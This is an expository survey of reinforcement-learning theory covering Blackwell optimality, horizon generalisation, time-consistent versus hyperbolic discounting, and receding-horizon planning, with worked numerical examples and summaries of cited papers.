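David Blackwell introduced a stricter criterion in 1962. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some value less than 1. In the workshop example, the Blackwell-optimal policy is to upgrade at once, and in the odd-even example it is policy b. Every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best possible average reward, but some policies with the best average reward, such as policy a, are not Blackwell optimal.

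Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. The discounted value of a stationary policy is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ, and two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many policies that choose one action per state, their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1.

Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, also study a series of criteria between the two. Each one multiplies the difference in discounted value between two policies by (1 − γ)^(−d) and lets γ approach 1. With d = −1 this compares average rewards. The lead of b over a is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which after this scaling tends to 0 for d = −1 and d = 0. The comparison first favours b at d = 1, where the limit is 1/2. A Blackwell-optimal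 policy meets the criterion for every d.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as a threshold above which any policy that is optimal with discounting is also Blackwell optimal, and proves that every finite problem has one. A planner who knows the threshold, or any upper bound on it, can find a Blackwell optimal policy by setting γ above that value and using standard methods for discounted problems.

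Allamigeon and colleagues give the sharpest bounds so far on how close to 1 this threshold can be. Take a problem with n states, whole-number rewards of size at most W, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M. Their result guarantees that γ is high enough if (1 − γ)/γ is smaller than

1 / (4W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C),

where C is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1, meaning the largest number of ways to choose a subset of a given size from n + 1 items. For the workshop, with two states, rewards up to 5 and no randomness, this gives 1/60, so any γ above about 0.984 is sufficient. The true threshold is 0.6.

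In other problems the threshold is extreme. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can do nothing or give up 1 unit of reward to try for a reward of 1 per step forever. With ten states and M = 10, an attempt succeeds only if nine one-in-ten chances in a row succeed. Trying becomes worthwhile when the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), reaches about a billion steps. An agent with γ at 0.99, or even 0.999999, does nothing, whereas the Blackwell-optimal policy is to keep trying.

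This example relies on small probabilities, but even in problems without randomness, the effective horizon may have to grow faster than any power of the number of states. Allamigeon and colleagues leave open exactly how fast. A much shorter effective horizon is enough if the goal is only the best average reward. They cite a 1996 result that, without randomness, 8Wn³ steps are enough for n states and rewards of at most W, which comes to 8,000 steps for ten states and rewards of at most 1. The running time of standard planning methods grows with the effective horizon.

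### Where the greedy action is always best

The greedy action, which is the one with the highest immediate reward, is optimal at every horizon if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, because the actions then differ only in immediate reward. This is the case when a website chooses an advertisement for each of a series of unrelated visitors. The greedy action is also optimal at every horizon if it leads to a future at least as good as any other action would, however many steps are left. The workshop doesn't meet this condition because selling means going without the better machines.

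The greedy policy can also be optimal when actions affect the future, though such problems are harder to find. *On the Optimal Scheduling of Independent, Symmetric and Time-Sensitive Tasks* (Iannello, Simeone and Spagnolini, 2011) describes one. At each step, a controller assigns a few servers to a larger number of nodes, each of which holds at most one task. Tasks arrive at random and may expire, and the controller finds out whether a node has a task only by serving it. The greedy policy serves the nodes most likely to have a task.

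A node the controller has just served is less likely to have a task at the next step than any node it passed over, and the waiting nodes keep their order. The greedy policy therefore serves the nodes in a fixed rotation. Iannello and colleagues prove that this is optimal for any number of steps, with or without discounting. Their proof assumes that the nodes are statistically alike, that their number is a multiple of the number of servers, and that a waiting node with a task now is at least as likely to have one at the next step as a waiting node without one. If nodes can hold several tasks, the greedy policy is generally not optimal.

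A small change in the dynamics can also determine whether one policy is optimal for every horizon. Iannello and colleagues cite earlier work on an agent that chooses which communication channel to use. Picking the channel most likely to be good is optimal if good channels tend to stay good, but it is not always optimal if they tend to turn bad.

One policy is also optimal for every horizon when a deterministic world has a single goal and the only reward is for reaching it. That policy is to take the shortest route, because if the shortest route takes too long, so does every other route.

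### Policies trained on nearby goals

If one policy is best for goals at every distance, a program might learn it from short tasks alone. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies when this works. It defines the horizon as the time needed to get from the start to the goal. A policy has horizon generalisation if being optimal for all nearby goals makes it optimal for distant ones too.

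They link this to a property they call planning invariance, which means that the policy chooses the same action when told to reach a distant goal as when told to reach a suitable waypoint on the way. Their proof repeatedly doubles the distance to the goal. Suppose the policy is optimal for every goal up to ten steps away. A goal twenty steps away has a waypoint halfway along the best route, and the policy starts with the same action it would take to reach that waypoint, so its first action is optimal for the distant goal too. The same argument extends the result from twenty steps to forty, and so on.

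A policy can achieve planning invariance by choosing actions with a learned measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct distance is never longer than a route through a waypoint. Distances may differ by direction, since going uphill can take longer than coming down. The proof also requires the policy to reach every nearby goal from every starting state, and it does not cover states that the program has never seen. Without planning invariance, a policy can be optimal for all goals within H steps but fail at H + 1.

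The argument applies to reaching goals, where the first part of a long route is itself a good short route. It would not help a program that had learned from two-step tasks in the workshop to sell, because the more closely it followed that policy on long tasks, the more it would lose.

Myers and colleagues measured what fraction of its success rate a policy keeps when the distance to the goal doubles. In a simple navigation task, a method called CMD-1, which builds in the triangle inequality, kept about 80%. Methods that used straight-line distance between learned representations kept about 50%, and one that used a general-purpose neural network kept less. If these fractions held for each doubling, three doublings would leave CMD-1 with 51% of its original success rate and the straight-line methods with about 13%. A random policy was perfectly invariant to planning, since it ignored its instructions,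 but it generalised poorly because it often missed even nearby goals.

Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some methods kept part of their success at the longer distances, but none kept all of it. In a large maze and with a simulated humanoid, also after training within 10 metres, CMD-1 kept more of its success than a standard architecture when the distance doubled. The tests went up to 50 metres. They leave robotic manipulation and language-based agents to future work.

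## Which ways of discounting let an agent keep to its plan

In an endless task, one stationary policy can be optimal from every date for an agent with exponential weights. An agent with other weights may not carry out its earlier plan. Suppose an agent gives a payment t days away the weight 1/(1 + t) and can have either $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31. Today it values the $100 at 3.23 and the $110 at 3.44, so it plans to wait for the $110. On day 30 it values them at 100 and 55, so it takes the $100. Economists and psychologists call this a preference reversal.

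The agent waits if the ratio of the later payment's weight to the earlier payment's weight is more than 100/110, or 0.909. This ratio is 31/32, or 0.97, on day 0. It falls as the payments approach, reaching 0.909 on day 21, when both payments have a discounted value of 10, and 0.5 on day 30. Switching to the earlier payment loses the agent 0.21, or about 6% of its plan's value, measured with the day 0 weights. For an agent that discounts exponentially, the ratio is γ on every day, so its choice doesn't change.

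Hyperbolic weights don't always cause a reversal. With weights of 1/(1 + κt) and κ below 0.1, the ratio stays above 0.909 to the end, and the agent waits for the $110 as planned. The agent could still reverse if the difference in waiting time were larger or the difference in money were smaller.

### The condition on the weights

Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a new set of weights at every date. Let dᵏₜ be the weight that the agent at date k puts on a reward at date t. At date k it chooses the plan with the highest value of

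dᵏₖrₖ + dᵏₖ₊₁rₖ₊₁ + dᵏₖ₊₂rₖ₊₂ + …

In Samuelson's discounted utility model, the weight depends only on the delay t − k. The wider model can also describe agents whose patience changes with age, such as people, who plan a few months ahead as children and also think about retirement as adults.

Their theorem is that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each date k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

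dᵏₜ = αₖd¹ₜ for all t ≥ k.

The agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down as time passes, but must keep their proportions. This is enough because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

A choice between two dated rewards is enough to prove that the condition is also necessary. If the proportions change, then for some dates s and t the ratio dₜ/dₛ differs between date 1 and date k. An agent choosing between a reward of r at date s and a reward of 1 at the later date t prefers the later reward whenever the ratio is greater than r. If r lies between the two ratios, the agent's preference therefore reverses between date 1 and date k. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) sets r halfway between them in its proof. In the opening example the ratios are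 0.97 and 0.5, so a reversal would also occur in a choice between $100 on day 31 and any sum on day 30 between $50 and about $97, such as $73.

The theorem covers all possible environments, so an agent can fail the condition and still never abandon a plan. For instance, if its actions have no effect on later states or rewards, its earlier and later selves never disagree about what to do. An agent that cares only about the present step also fails the condition. It has no preferred plan for tomorrow to abandon, but when tomorrow comes it will care what happens that day. Under the theorem, this counts as a change in its preferences.

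### Why only exponential weights can move with the agent

To derive Strotz's result, suppose the weights depend only on delay, with w₀ for a reward now, w₁ for a reward one day away, and so on. Today, the agent gives tomorrow and the two days after it the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Tomorrow, it will give the same three days the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂. The agent is time-consistent only if the first list is a multiple of the second. If the multiple is γ, then w₁ = γw₀, w₂ = γw₁ = γ²w₀ and w₃ = γw₂ = γ³w₀, so the weights are exponential.

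*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) models a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over a fixed period in continuous time. The consumer's best plan equalizes discounted marginal utility across all dates, where discounted marginal utility is the weight on a date times the satisfaction from a little more consumption then. A consumer who recalculates later will keep to the original plan, whatever the starting date, only if the weights fall at a constant proportional rate. Strotz called this the "harmony case".

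Suppose marginal utility is inversely proportional to the amount consumed, so that the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights. A consumer with 110 units, three days and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 plans to consume 60, 30 and 20. On the second day, 50 units remain and the weights on the last two days are now 1 and 1/2, so the consumer takes 33.3 units instead of 30 and leaves 16.7 for the last day. Strotz calls someone who keeps overspending this way without recognising the pattern a "spendthrift". With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 and a stock of 70, the plan is 40, 20 and 10. On the second day, the consumer divides the remaining 30 units two to one, taking 20 and leaving 10 as planned.

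An agent can still care about particular dates. Strotz's example is champagne on 26 September, which he might value because the day is close or because it is his birthday. A preference for birthdays gives the date the same extra weight in January as in August, so it causes no reversal. His model includes such preferences in the utility of consumption on each date, and only the effect of delay has to be exponential. He thought economists had commonly overlooked the distinction between date and delay because it makes no difference in a theory that keeps the present date fixed.

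### Discounting and age

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem also shows how to construct consistent agents by choosing any weights for the calendar dates and keeping them fixed. The table applies the theorem to the common kinds of discounting. Dates start at 1, so k is also the agent's age in steps. The effective horizon is the sum of the weights from date k onwards, divided by the weight on date k. For exponential discounting, this is 1/(1 − γ).

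| Discounting | Weight on date t, seen from date k | Effective horizon at age k | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline at date m | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | m − k | yes |
| Moving horizon of length H | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | H | no |
| Exponential | γ^(t − k) | 1/(1 − γ) | yes |
| Hyperbolic, by delay | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | infinite | no |
| Power, with β > 1 | t^(−β) | about k/(β − 1) | yes |
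| None | 1 | infinite | yes |

A consistent agent's horizon can shrink, stay constant or grow. It grows under power discounting, which gives a reward on day k the weight 1/k^β. With β = 2, an agent on day 10 gives a reward about 4 days ahead half the weight of an immediate one, and on day 1,000 it does the same for a reward about 414 days ahead. The agent still keeps to its plan, because the weight of each day doesn't depend on when the agent chooses. Days 30 and 31 always have weights of 1/900 and 1/961, a ratio of 0.94, so it always prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. For days 5 and 6 the ratio is 0.69, so it always prefers $100 on day 5 to $110 on day 6.

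Lattimore and Hutter find power discounting attractive partly because it encourages exploration. An agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts may, if it discounts exponentially, stop experimenting and settle on a worse machine, because the benefits of learning more are too far in the future. Under power discounting, the agent's horizon grows with age, so it has more reason to keep exploring. With a fixed deadline, by contrast, the designer must know the agent's lifetime in advance.

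A person can become more patient with age and still be inconsistent. Someone who starts saving for retirement at 40 is consistent only if their younger self already gave the later years the same relative weights. Similarly, an agent that unexpectedly switches its discount rate from 1% a day to 20% in February would have been consistent if it had planned from the start to apply 1% to the days before February and 20% to later days.

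Hyperbolic discounting also has an infinite effective horizon, which is a separate problem. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so every plan that earns a steady reward forever has infinite value, and the agent cannot rank such plans by their totals. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the denominator, 1 + κ(t − k), to a power β slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite. The agent is still time-inconsistent, because the weights depend only on delay and are not exponential.

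### When the weights are almost consistent

A computer rounds its numbers, so even a program designed to discount exponentially may use slightly different proportions at different dates. Lattimore and Hutter show that such small errors do limited damage. They measure the damage as regret, which is the value of the best plan minus the value of what the agent does, both judged by its weights at date 1. They assume that each later self chooses the best plan by its own weights and ignores that its successors may depart from it.

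Let Δₖ be the total difference between the weights at dates k and k + 1, added up over all dates from k + 1 onwards. Let T be the first date at which the remaining rewards, by the original weights, can be worth at most ε. If every reward is between 0 and 1, then

regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_(T−1).

This is the bound in the 2013 version, which drops a term from the original. Scaling a set of weights doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so each set should first be scaled to match the others as closely as possible. If rounding errors then change the weights by a total of 0.001 at each step, they add less than 0.1 to the bound over 100 steps.

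The bound also covers programs that can calculate only a limited number of steps ahead. Suppose a program looks 50 steps ahead with γ at 0.9. Each step adds one new date to its window, but the program's original weights give that date at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The bound is less than 0.06, while the highest possible return over an endless task is 10. Without discounting, each new date has a weight of 1, so the bound for a window of H steps is H. That is the most the agent could earn in the window, so the bound guarantees nothing, and an agent of this kind can postpone a reward forever.

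No general bound of this form can be much tighter. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that at every step ignores the current reward but gives full weight to almost all later ones. It can start collecting a steady income at the next step or wait one step longer for a slightly higher income. It always plans to start at the next step, but when that step arrives, it ignores the income it would miss then and waits again, so it never collects any. By its original weights, it loses everything its first plan would have earned, a loss nearly equal to the bound.

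### Two readings of hyperbolic discounting

Whether an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + κt) is consistent depends on where t starts. If t is the delay from the present, the weight on each future date is recalculated at every step, and the agent is inconsistent. If t is the time since a fixed date, such as the beginning of an episode, each date's weight stays the same and the agent is consistent.

The two agents make the same plan on the start date. Suppose κ is 1 and the agent knows that on a certain day it will have a choice between $100 that day and $110 the next.

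| Day of the offer | Both agents' plan on day 0 | Choice with anchored weights | Choice with re-anchored weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | take $100 | take $100 | take $100 |
| 5 | take $100 | take $100 | take $100 |
| 10 | wait for $110 | wait for $110 | take $100 |
| 30 | wait for $110 | wait for $110 | take $100 |

The agent with anchored weights always does what it planned, but it treats the same offer differently on different days, so its policy must depend on the date. The re-anchoring agent always takes the $100, so an observer would see a stationary policy and might not suspect that the agent had planned to wait. Whether an agent acts the same way every day is therefore a poor test of whether it keeps to its plans.

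With anchored weights, Bellman's recursion needs only one change. The constant γ becomes a factor that depends on the date,

γₜ = dₜ₊₁/dₜ = (1 + κt)/(1 + κ(t + 1)),

where dₜ is the weight on date t. The value function also has to depend on the date:

Vₜ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γₜ E Vₜ₊₁(s′) ].

If κ is 0.05, γₜ starts at 0.952, reaches 0.99 after 79 steps and keeps rising towards 1. Backward induction can solve this recursion if the task has a known end.

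The phrase "preference reversal" can hide the difference between the two agents, because researchers use it both for a change of mind about the same two payments as time passes and for a pattern in choices made on a single day. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of the second use, in which a stranger offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money now, but would choose the larger sum if the payment dates were 365 and 366 days from now. These two answers violate stationarity, in Halevy's terms, but they don't show a violation of time consistency, because nobody has asked the same people again on day 365.

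### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown risk

Reading γ as a per-step survival probability assumes a known, constant risk. The probability of surviving t steps is then e^(−λt), where λ is the hazard rate, so γ = e^(−λ). Fedus and colleagues describe Sozou's 1998 argument that an agent should discount hyperbolically if it doesn't know the hazard rate.

Suppose the agent's belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean κ, whose density is (1/κ)e^(−λ/κ). It averages the probability of survival over all possible hazard rates:

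∫ (1/κ) e^(−λ/κ) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/κ) / (1/κ + t) = 1/(1 + κt).

Other beliefs about the hazard produce other discount functions. Hyperbolic weights fall more slowly later on because an agent that has survived a long time probably faced a low hazard all along.

A simpler case has only two possible hazard rates. An animal finds a feeding ground that is equally likely to be safe or to have a predator that kills the animal with probability 1/2 each day. Its chance of surviving the first day is 75%. If it survives three days, the probability that the ground is safe rises to 89%, and its chance of surviving a fourth day is 94%.

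Sozou's agent updates in the same way. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive how the expected hazard falls with survival for a broader family of beliefs. For Sozou's belief, the expected hazard after surviving s steps is κ/(1 + κs). The agent gives a reward n further steps away the weight 1/(1 + κ′n), where κ′ is that lower hazard. These weights are the original anchored weights divided by the original weight on date s, so the agent is consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

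Sozou's argument therefore supports anchored weights. With κ at 1, an agent that has survived 30 days should use κ′ = 1/31. The $110 it can have tomorrow is worth $106.56 today, more than the $100, so it waits as planned. An agent that returns to κ = 1 every morning ignores what it has learned from surviving. Resetting κ to 1 would be reasonable with a new stranger whose promises are equally uncertain, but not midway through waiting for the same one.

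### Learning to discount hyperbolically

Fedus and colleagues wanted an agent that discounts hyperbolically but can learn with the standard methods for exponential discounting. They used the fact that hyperbolic weights are a mixture of exponential ones:

1/(1 + κt) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) γᵗ dγ, with w(γ) = (1/κ) γ^(1/κ − 1).

When κ is 1, w(γ) is 1 for every γ, so the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t) is the average of γᵗ over all discount factors between 0 and 1. Their agent uses a neural network to estimate each action's value for a finite set of discount factors. It adds these estimates using fixed weights and picks the action with the highest total. They also found that learning values for many discount factors at once often improved a strong Atari-playing program, apart from any effect of hyperbolic discounting.

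However, their policy depends only on the current state. The agent combines the estimates in the same proportions at every step, so the discount weights restart from the present each time. Schultheis and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this keeps the value function and the policy static, so the agent cannot change its preferences as its expected hazard falls. Their own method makes a state's value depend on time as well. In continuous time, it discounts a reward at time τ by S(τ)/S(t), the probability of surviving until τ given survival until the present time t. A neural network receives both the state and the time as inputs.

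Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, show how to correct the mixture of exponential agents. If discount factor γᵢ starts with weight wᵢ, then at step t its weight should be

wᵢγᵢᵗ / (w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + … + wₘγₘᵗ).

Multiplying each weight by its discount factor γᵢ at every step and then renormalizing is Bayes' rule if γᵢ is the probability of surviving one step. Suppose a mixture starts with equal weights on discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. After five steps, the weights should be 5% and 95%. An agent that keeps the weights equal behaves as if the episode had just begun.

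Fedus and colleagues' policy may be a fair model of a person who restarts discounting from the present each day, but it is the wrong policy for maximising expected reward under an unknown hazard, which was the motivation they gave. Moghimi and colleagues aim for the policy that is best by the discount weights at the start of the episode, and describe this as assuming that the agent has committed itself in advance.

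In an endless task, γₜ approaches 1 and the usual guarantee that Bellman's equation has a unique solution no longer holds. Moghimi and colleagues therefore propose capping γₜ below 1. With κ at 0.05 and a cap of 0.99, the agent would discount hyperbolically for the first 79 steps and exponentially afterwards. From then on, a stationary policy is enough, at least for an agent that maximises expected reward. Each date still has a fixed weight under the cap, so the agent remains consistent.

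### How much the correction helps

Moghimi and colleagues first compared the corrected agent with Fedus and colleagues' version on two small tasks, and the corrected agent earned higher returns in both. In one task, the agent holds an option to sell an asset for 100 at any time before a deadline. The asset's price fluctuates around 100, and at each step the agent either sells or waits in case the price falls. In the other, the agent lands a simulated spacecraft in wind, where a successful landing usually scores between 100 and 140 and a crash subtracts 100 points.

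They then trained agents on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game, and left out some particularly hard games. The corrected agent used ten discount factors and a κ of 0.05. Training lasted 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length. The table compares the corrected agent's returns with those of four others.

| Compared with | Games in which the corrected agent did better | Median improvement |
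|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions, no clock | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Fixed proportions, with a clock | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Ten discount factors, acting only on the largest | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |
| A single discount factor of 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |

Comparing the corrected agent with the clock-equipped one is the best test of the correction, because both receive the time as an input and differ only in how they weight the discount factors. The corrected agent's mean improvement was 39.9% over the agent without a clock and 15.7% over the agent with one. A large part of the 39.9% may therefore come from knowing the time, which Pardo and colleagues had already found useful with ordinary exponential discounting. The two exponential agents in the last rows also had no clock, so their lower returns don't show that hyperbolic discounting is better for playing Atari. The corrected weights also make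 the agent more far-sighted as a game goes on, which could improve its score whether or not it keeps to a plan.

A simulated investment task shows how anchored hyperbolic weights affect an agent's choices. The agent starts with a wealth of 100 and can buy an early goal for 100 halfway through, a late goal for 150 at the end, or both if it can afford them. The late goal is worth twice as much as the early one. Over 30 periods, an agent with γ = 0.99 bought the early goal in 27.5% of runs and the late goal in 69.8%. An agent with hyperbolic weights and κ = 0.05 bought the early goal in 43.8% of runs and the late goal in 58.7%. Over 10 periods the difference was much smaller, and the two agents bought the early goal in 25.7% and 28.3% of runs, respectively.

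Moghimi and colleagues conclude that exponential discounting fails to capture preference reversals, but these results could also reflect a difference in overall impatience. Rewards arrive on only two dates, so the policy that maximises expected value depends only on the ratio of the two dates' discount weights. In the 30-period task, this ratio is 0.70 under hyperbolic discounting, and exponential discounting with a γ of about 0.976 gives the same ratio and therefore the same best policy. In the 10-period task the matching γ is about 0.964, so an exponential agent could imitate the hyperbolic one in either task, but not in both with the same γ.

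## Planning a few steps ahead and then replanning

Many programs cannot calculate to the end of their task, so they plan over a short window, take the first action, and then plan again from the resulting state. Control engineers call this model predictive control or receding-horizon planning. A chess program that searches a fixed number of moves deep before each move works the same way, as do many programs that use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action by simulating many continuations. Replanning lets the program correct for surprises, because each new plan starts from the real state rather than the predicted one.

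The planning window has a constant length, so the horizon moves forward as the program runs. Chang (2022) defines this method in *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*. The planner finds the best policy for a task of H steps, keeps only the rule for the first step, and applies that rule at every date, so it always acts as if exactly H steps were left.

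### Selling forever and stopping never

In the workshop, selling earns 3 per step, and an upgrade raises later earnings to 5. Selling is best with two steps left, but upgrading is best with three. A manager who doesn't discount and always looks two steps ahead therefore sells forever, while one who looks three steps ahead upgrades immediately. Over 100 steps, the first manager earns 300 and the second earns 495. The first manager is always short-sighted but never departs from an earlier plan, because each plan already includes selling at the next step.

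Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the agent keeps changing its plan. At each step it can stop and collect a reward, or continue and receive nothing. Stopping pays 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, so it plans to continue once and then stop. At the next step it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 a step later, and puts off stopping again. It never collects a reward unless it can predict its own delays and plan around them.

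For an agent with no window and exponential discounting at γ = 0.9, the first four opportunities are worth 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583. The agent plans to stop at the third and does so. The sliding window's weights change their proportions from step to step, and Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows that a consistent agent's weights cannot do this.

### How much a short window can cost

With exponential discounting inside the window, there is a limit to what the planner can lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and let V_H be the value of the best H-step plan. After one step, H − 1 steps of that plan remain, but the new window has room for H. The planner can keep the old plan and add a step, which cannot lower the total because no reward is negative. Each new plan is therefore worth at least as much as the rest of the old one, and in the long run the planner earns at least V_H. The best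 policy for the endless task can beat V_H only through rewards that lie beyond the window, so

loss ≤ γ^H · R/(1 − γ).

If rewards can be negative, the added step may do harm and the bound doubles. DeWeese and Qu (2024), in *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, prove the doubled bound for teams of agents that can communicate only when they are close together.

In the workshop at γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss from a two-step window is 40.5. The actual loss is 15, because selling forever is worth 30 and upgrading at once is worth 45. The bound guarantees a loss below 1 only when the window is at least 38 steps, but a three-step window is enough to remove the loss entirely.

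The argument fails without discounting. At any date, the planner has earned at least V_H minus the value of its current plan, and that plan's value approaches zero over time when discounted back to the start. In the undiscounted stopping problem, the values of the agent's successive plans instead rise from 2/3 to 3/4 to 4/5 and so on, and the agent never receives any of them. If the same two-step planner discounts at 0.9, it stops at the third opportunity, because 3/4 now is worth more than 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72.

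### What cures which failure

The usual remedies do not work equally well on both problems.

| Planner | Workshop | Stopping problem |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step window | sells forever | never stops |
| Two-step window, γ = 0.9 | sells forever | stops at the third opportunity |
| Longer window, no discounting | upgrades at once | never stops |
| Two-step window; every plan must end upgraded, or stopped | upgrades at once | never stops |
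| Two-step window with exact terminal values, γ = 0.9 | upgrades at once | stops at the third opportunity |
| Fixed deadline after ten steps | upgrades at once | stops at the tenth opportunity |

A longer window helps the workshop manager because three steps are enough to recover the cost of upgrading. In the stopping problem, the reward for waiting never runs out, so an agent that looks 100 steps ahead always plans to stop at the last of them. A fixed deadline solves this because the agent gets closer to it with each step. If someone keeps extending the deadline, the agent is again planning over a moving window.

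A terminal value is an estimate of what the agent can still earn after the window. The planner adds it to the end of each plan. If the estimate is exact, planning one step ahead is enough, because the calculation is then Bellman's equation. At γ = 0.9, for example, the upgraded workshop is worth 50 and the old one 45, and a one-step planner given these values upgrades at once. A rough estimate leads to the same choice if it puts the upgraded workshop more than 3.33 above the old one.

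If the estimate of the terminal value is wrong by at most ξ in any state, the loss is at most 2γ^H · ξ/(1 − γ). *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) states the one-step case, and each further step of planning multiplies the error by γ. Leaving out the terminal value is the same as estimating it as zero, which can be wrong by as much as R/(1 − γ). Chang therefore calls the choice of terminal value critical, even though its effect shrinks exponentially as the planning window grows.

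Terminal values don't help in the stopping problem unless the agent also discounts. An agent that hasn't stopped can still get a reward arbitrarily close to 1, so an accurate undiscounted estimate of the value of continuing is 1, which is always more than the reward for stopping.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested planning windows of 1, 5 and 9 steps with a learned terminal value, in a simulated task where a safety system overrides dangerous actions. The five-step planner earned much more reward than the one-step planner and triggered fewer overrides, so planning a few steps ahead evidently still helped despite the learned value. The nine-step planner eventually performed no better than the five-step one.

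### Vehicles that stay where they are

Control engineers often add a terminal constraint, which requires every plan to end at the target or in a region from which the controller knows how to reach it. This works when each step away from the target has a cost. After one step, the planner can follow the rest of its old plan and then stay at the target at no further cost. The total is lower than the old plan's by the cost of the step just taken, and the best new plan's cost is no higher. The planned cost therefore keeps falling as the vehicle approaches the target. In the stopping problem, waiting has no cost, so the agent can keep satisfying the constraint by planning, at every step, to stop at the next one.

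Some vehicles never set off if their controller has no terminal constraint or terminal cost. Rosenfelder, Ebel and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Model Predictive Control of Non-Holonomic Vehicles* for a car, a two-wheeled robot, and the same robot with one or two trailers. The controller uses the conventional quadratic cost, which adds up squared distance from the target and squared control effort. For any window length, there are starting positions near the target from which the lowest-cost plan is to do nothing.

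One such position is directly beside a parking space. The vehicle cannot slide sideways, so it has to swing forwards, backwards and round, and the sideways distance it gains grows only with the square of the swing. Correcting an error of 0.01 metres takes swings of very roughly 0.1 metres. The squared penalty for those swings is around 0.01, while the squared error is only 0.0001. A longer window gives the vehicle more time to benefit from the correction, but some errors will always be too small to be worth correcting. The vehicle carries out its plan exactly, so this case resembles the workshop rather than the stopping problem.

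Rosenfelder and colleagues address the problem by changing the cost function so that errors in the hard-to-correct directions count more near the target. They proved that the controller then reaches the target from nearby positions if the window is long enough, and they tested some of their controllers on real robots, including one with a trailer.

Krendelsberger, Krauspenhaar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Predictive Control* that terminal constraints are difficult to design for these vehicles. The standard method starts from a linear approximation of the vehicle's motion, in which the vehicle can no longer reach every position, so engineers have to construct the constraints by hand for each type of vehicle. Krendelsberger and colleagues instead give a general procedure for deriving a suitable cost function from the geometry of the vehicle's motion, and demonstrate it in a simulation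 of an articulated vehicle.

### When looking further ahead makes things worse

If the planner's model of the world is accurate, the main drawback of a longer window is the extra computation. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) defines the "effective planning horizon" of a battery operator with perfect forecasts as the length beyond which a longer window adds no profit. If the model is inaccurate, a longer window can make the planner's decisions worse.

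Suppose the upgraded workshop would earn only 2.5 per step, but the manager's model predicts 5. Selling forever is then the right policy. A manager with a two-step window sells because they count the mistaken figure only once, but a manager with a three-step window counts it twice and so upgrades.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, compare planning too far ahead with an inaccurate model to overfitting, in which an overly flexible statistical model fits the noise in a small sample. They distinguish the discount factor used to evaluate the agent from a possibly lower one, γ, that the agent uses to plan. If γ = 0 and the agent knows the immediate rewards, errors in its model of what happens next don't affect its choices. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the transition probabilities, so there are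 more ways for a bad policy to look best in a small sample.

Their bound on the loss has two parts. Let γₑ be the discount factor for judging performance, γ the one for planning, and n the number of times the agent has sampled each action in each state. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ (γₑ − γ)R / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2SAP/δ)/(2n)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and P is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first part is the cost of short-sightedness and falls to zero as γ approaches γₑ. The second is the cost of errors in the model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. The best γ for the bound is usually somewhere in between and increases with n.

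The bound is numerically too loose to use. With ten states, two actions, 50 samples of each, γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the bound at 95% confidence is more than 100R, the highest possible return.

The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and judged performance at γₑ = 0.99. The agents estimated their models from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about three steps instead of 100. These problems probably favour short horizons, because each action leads at random to one of five states and the effect of an early choice soon fades. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, examines which features of the rewards and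 transitions keep the loss from a short horizon small when the model is accurate.

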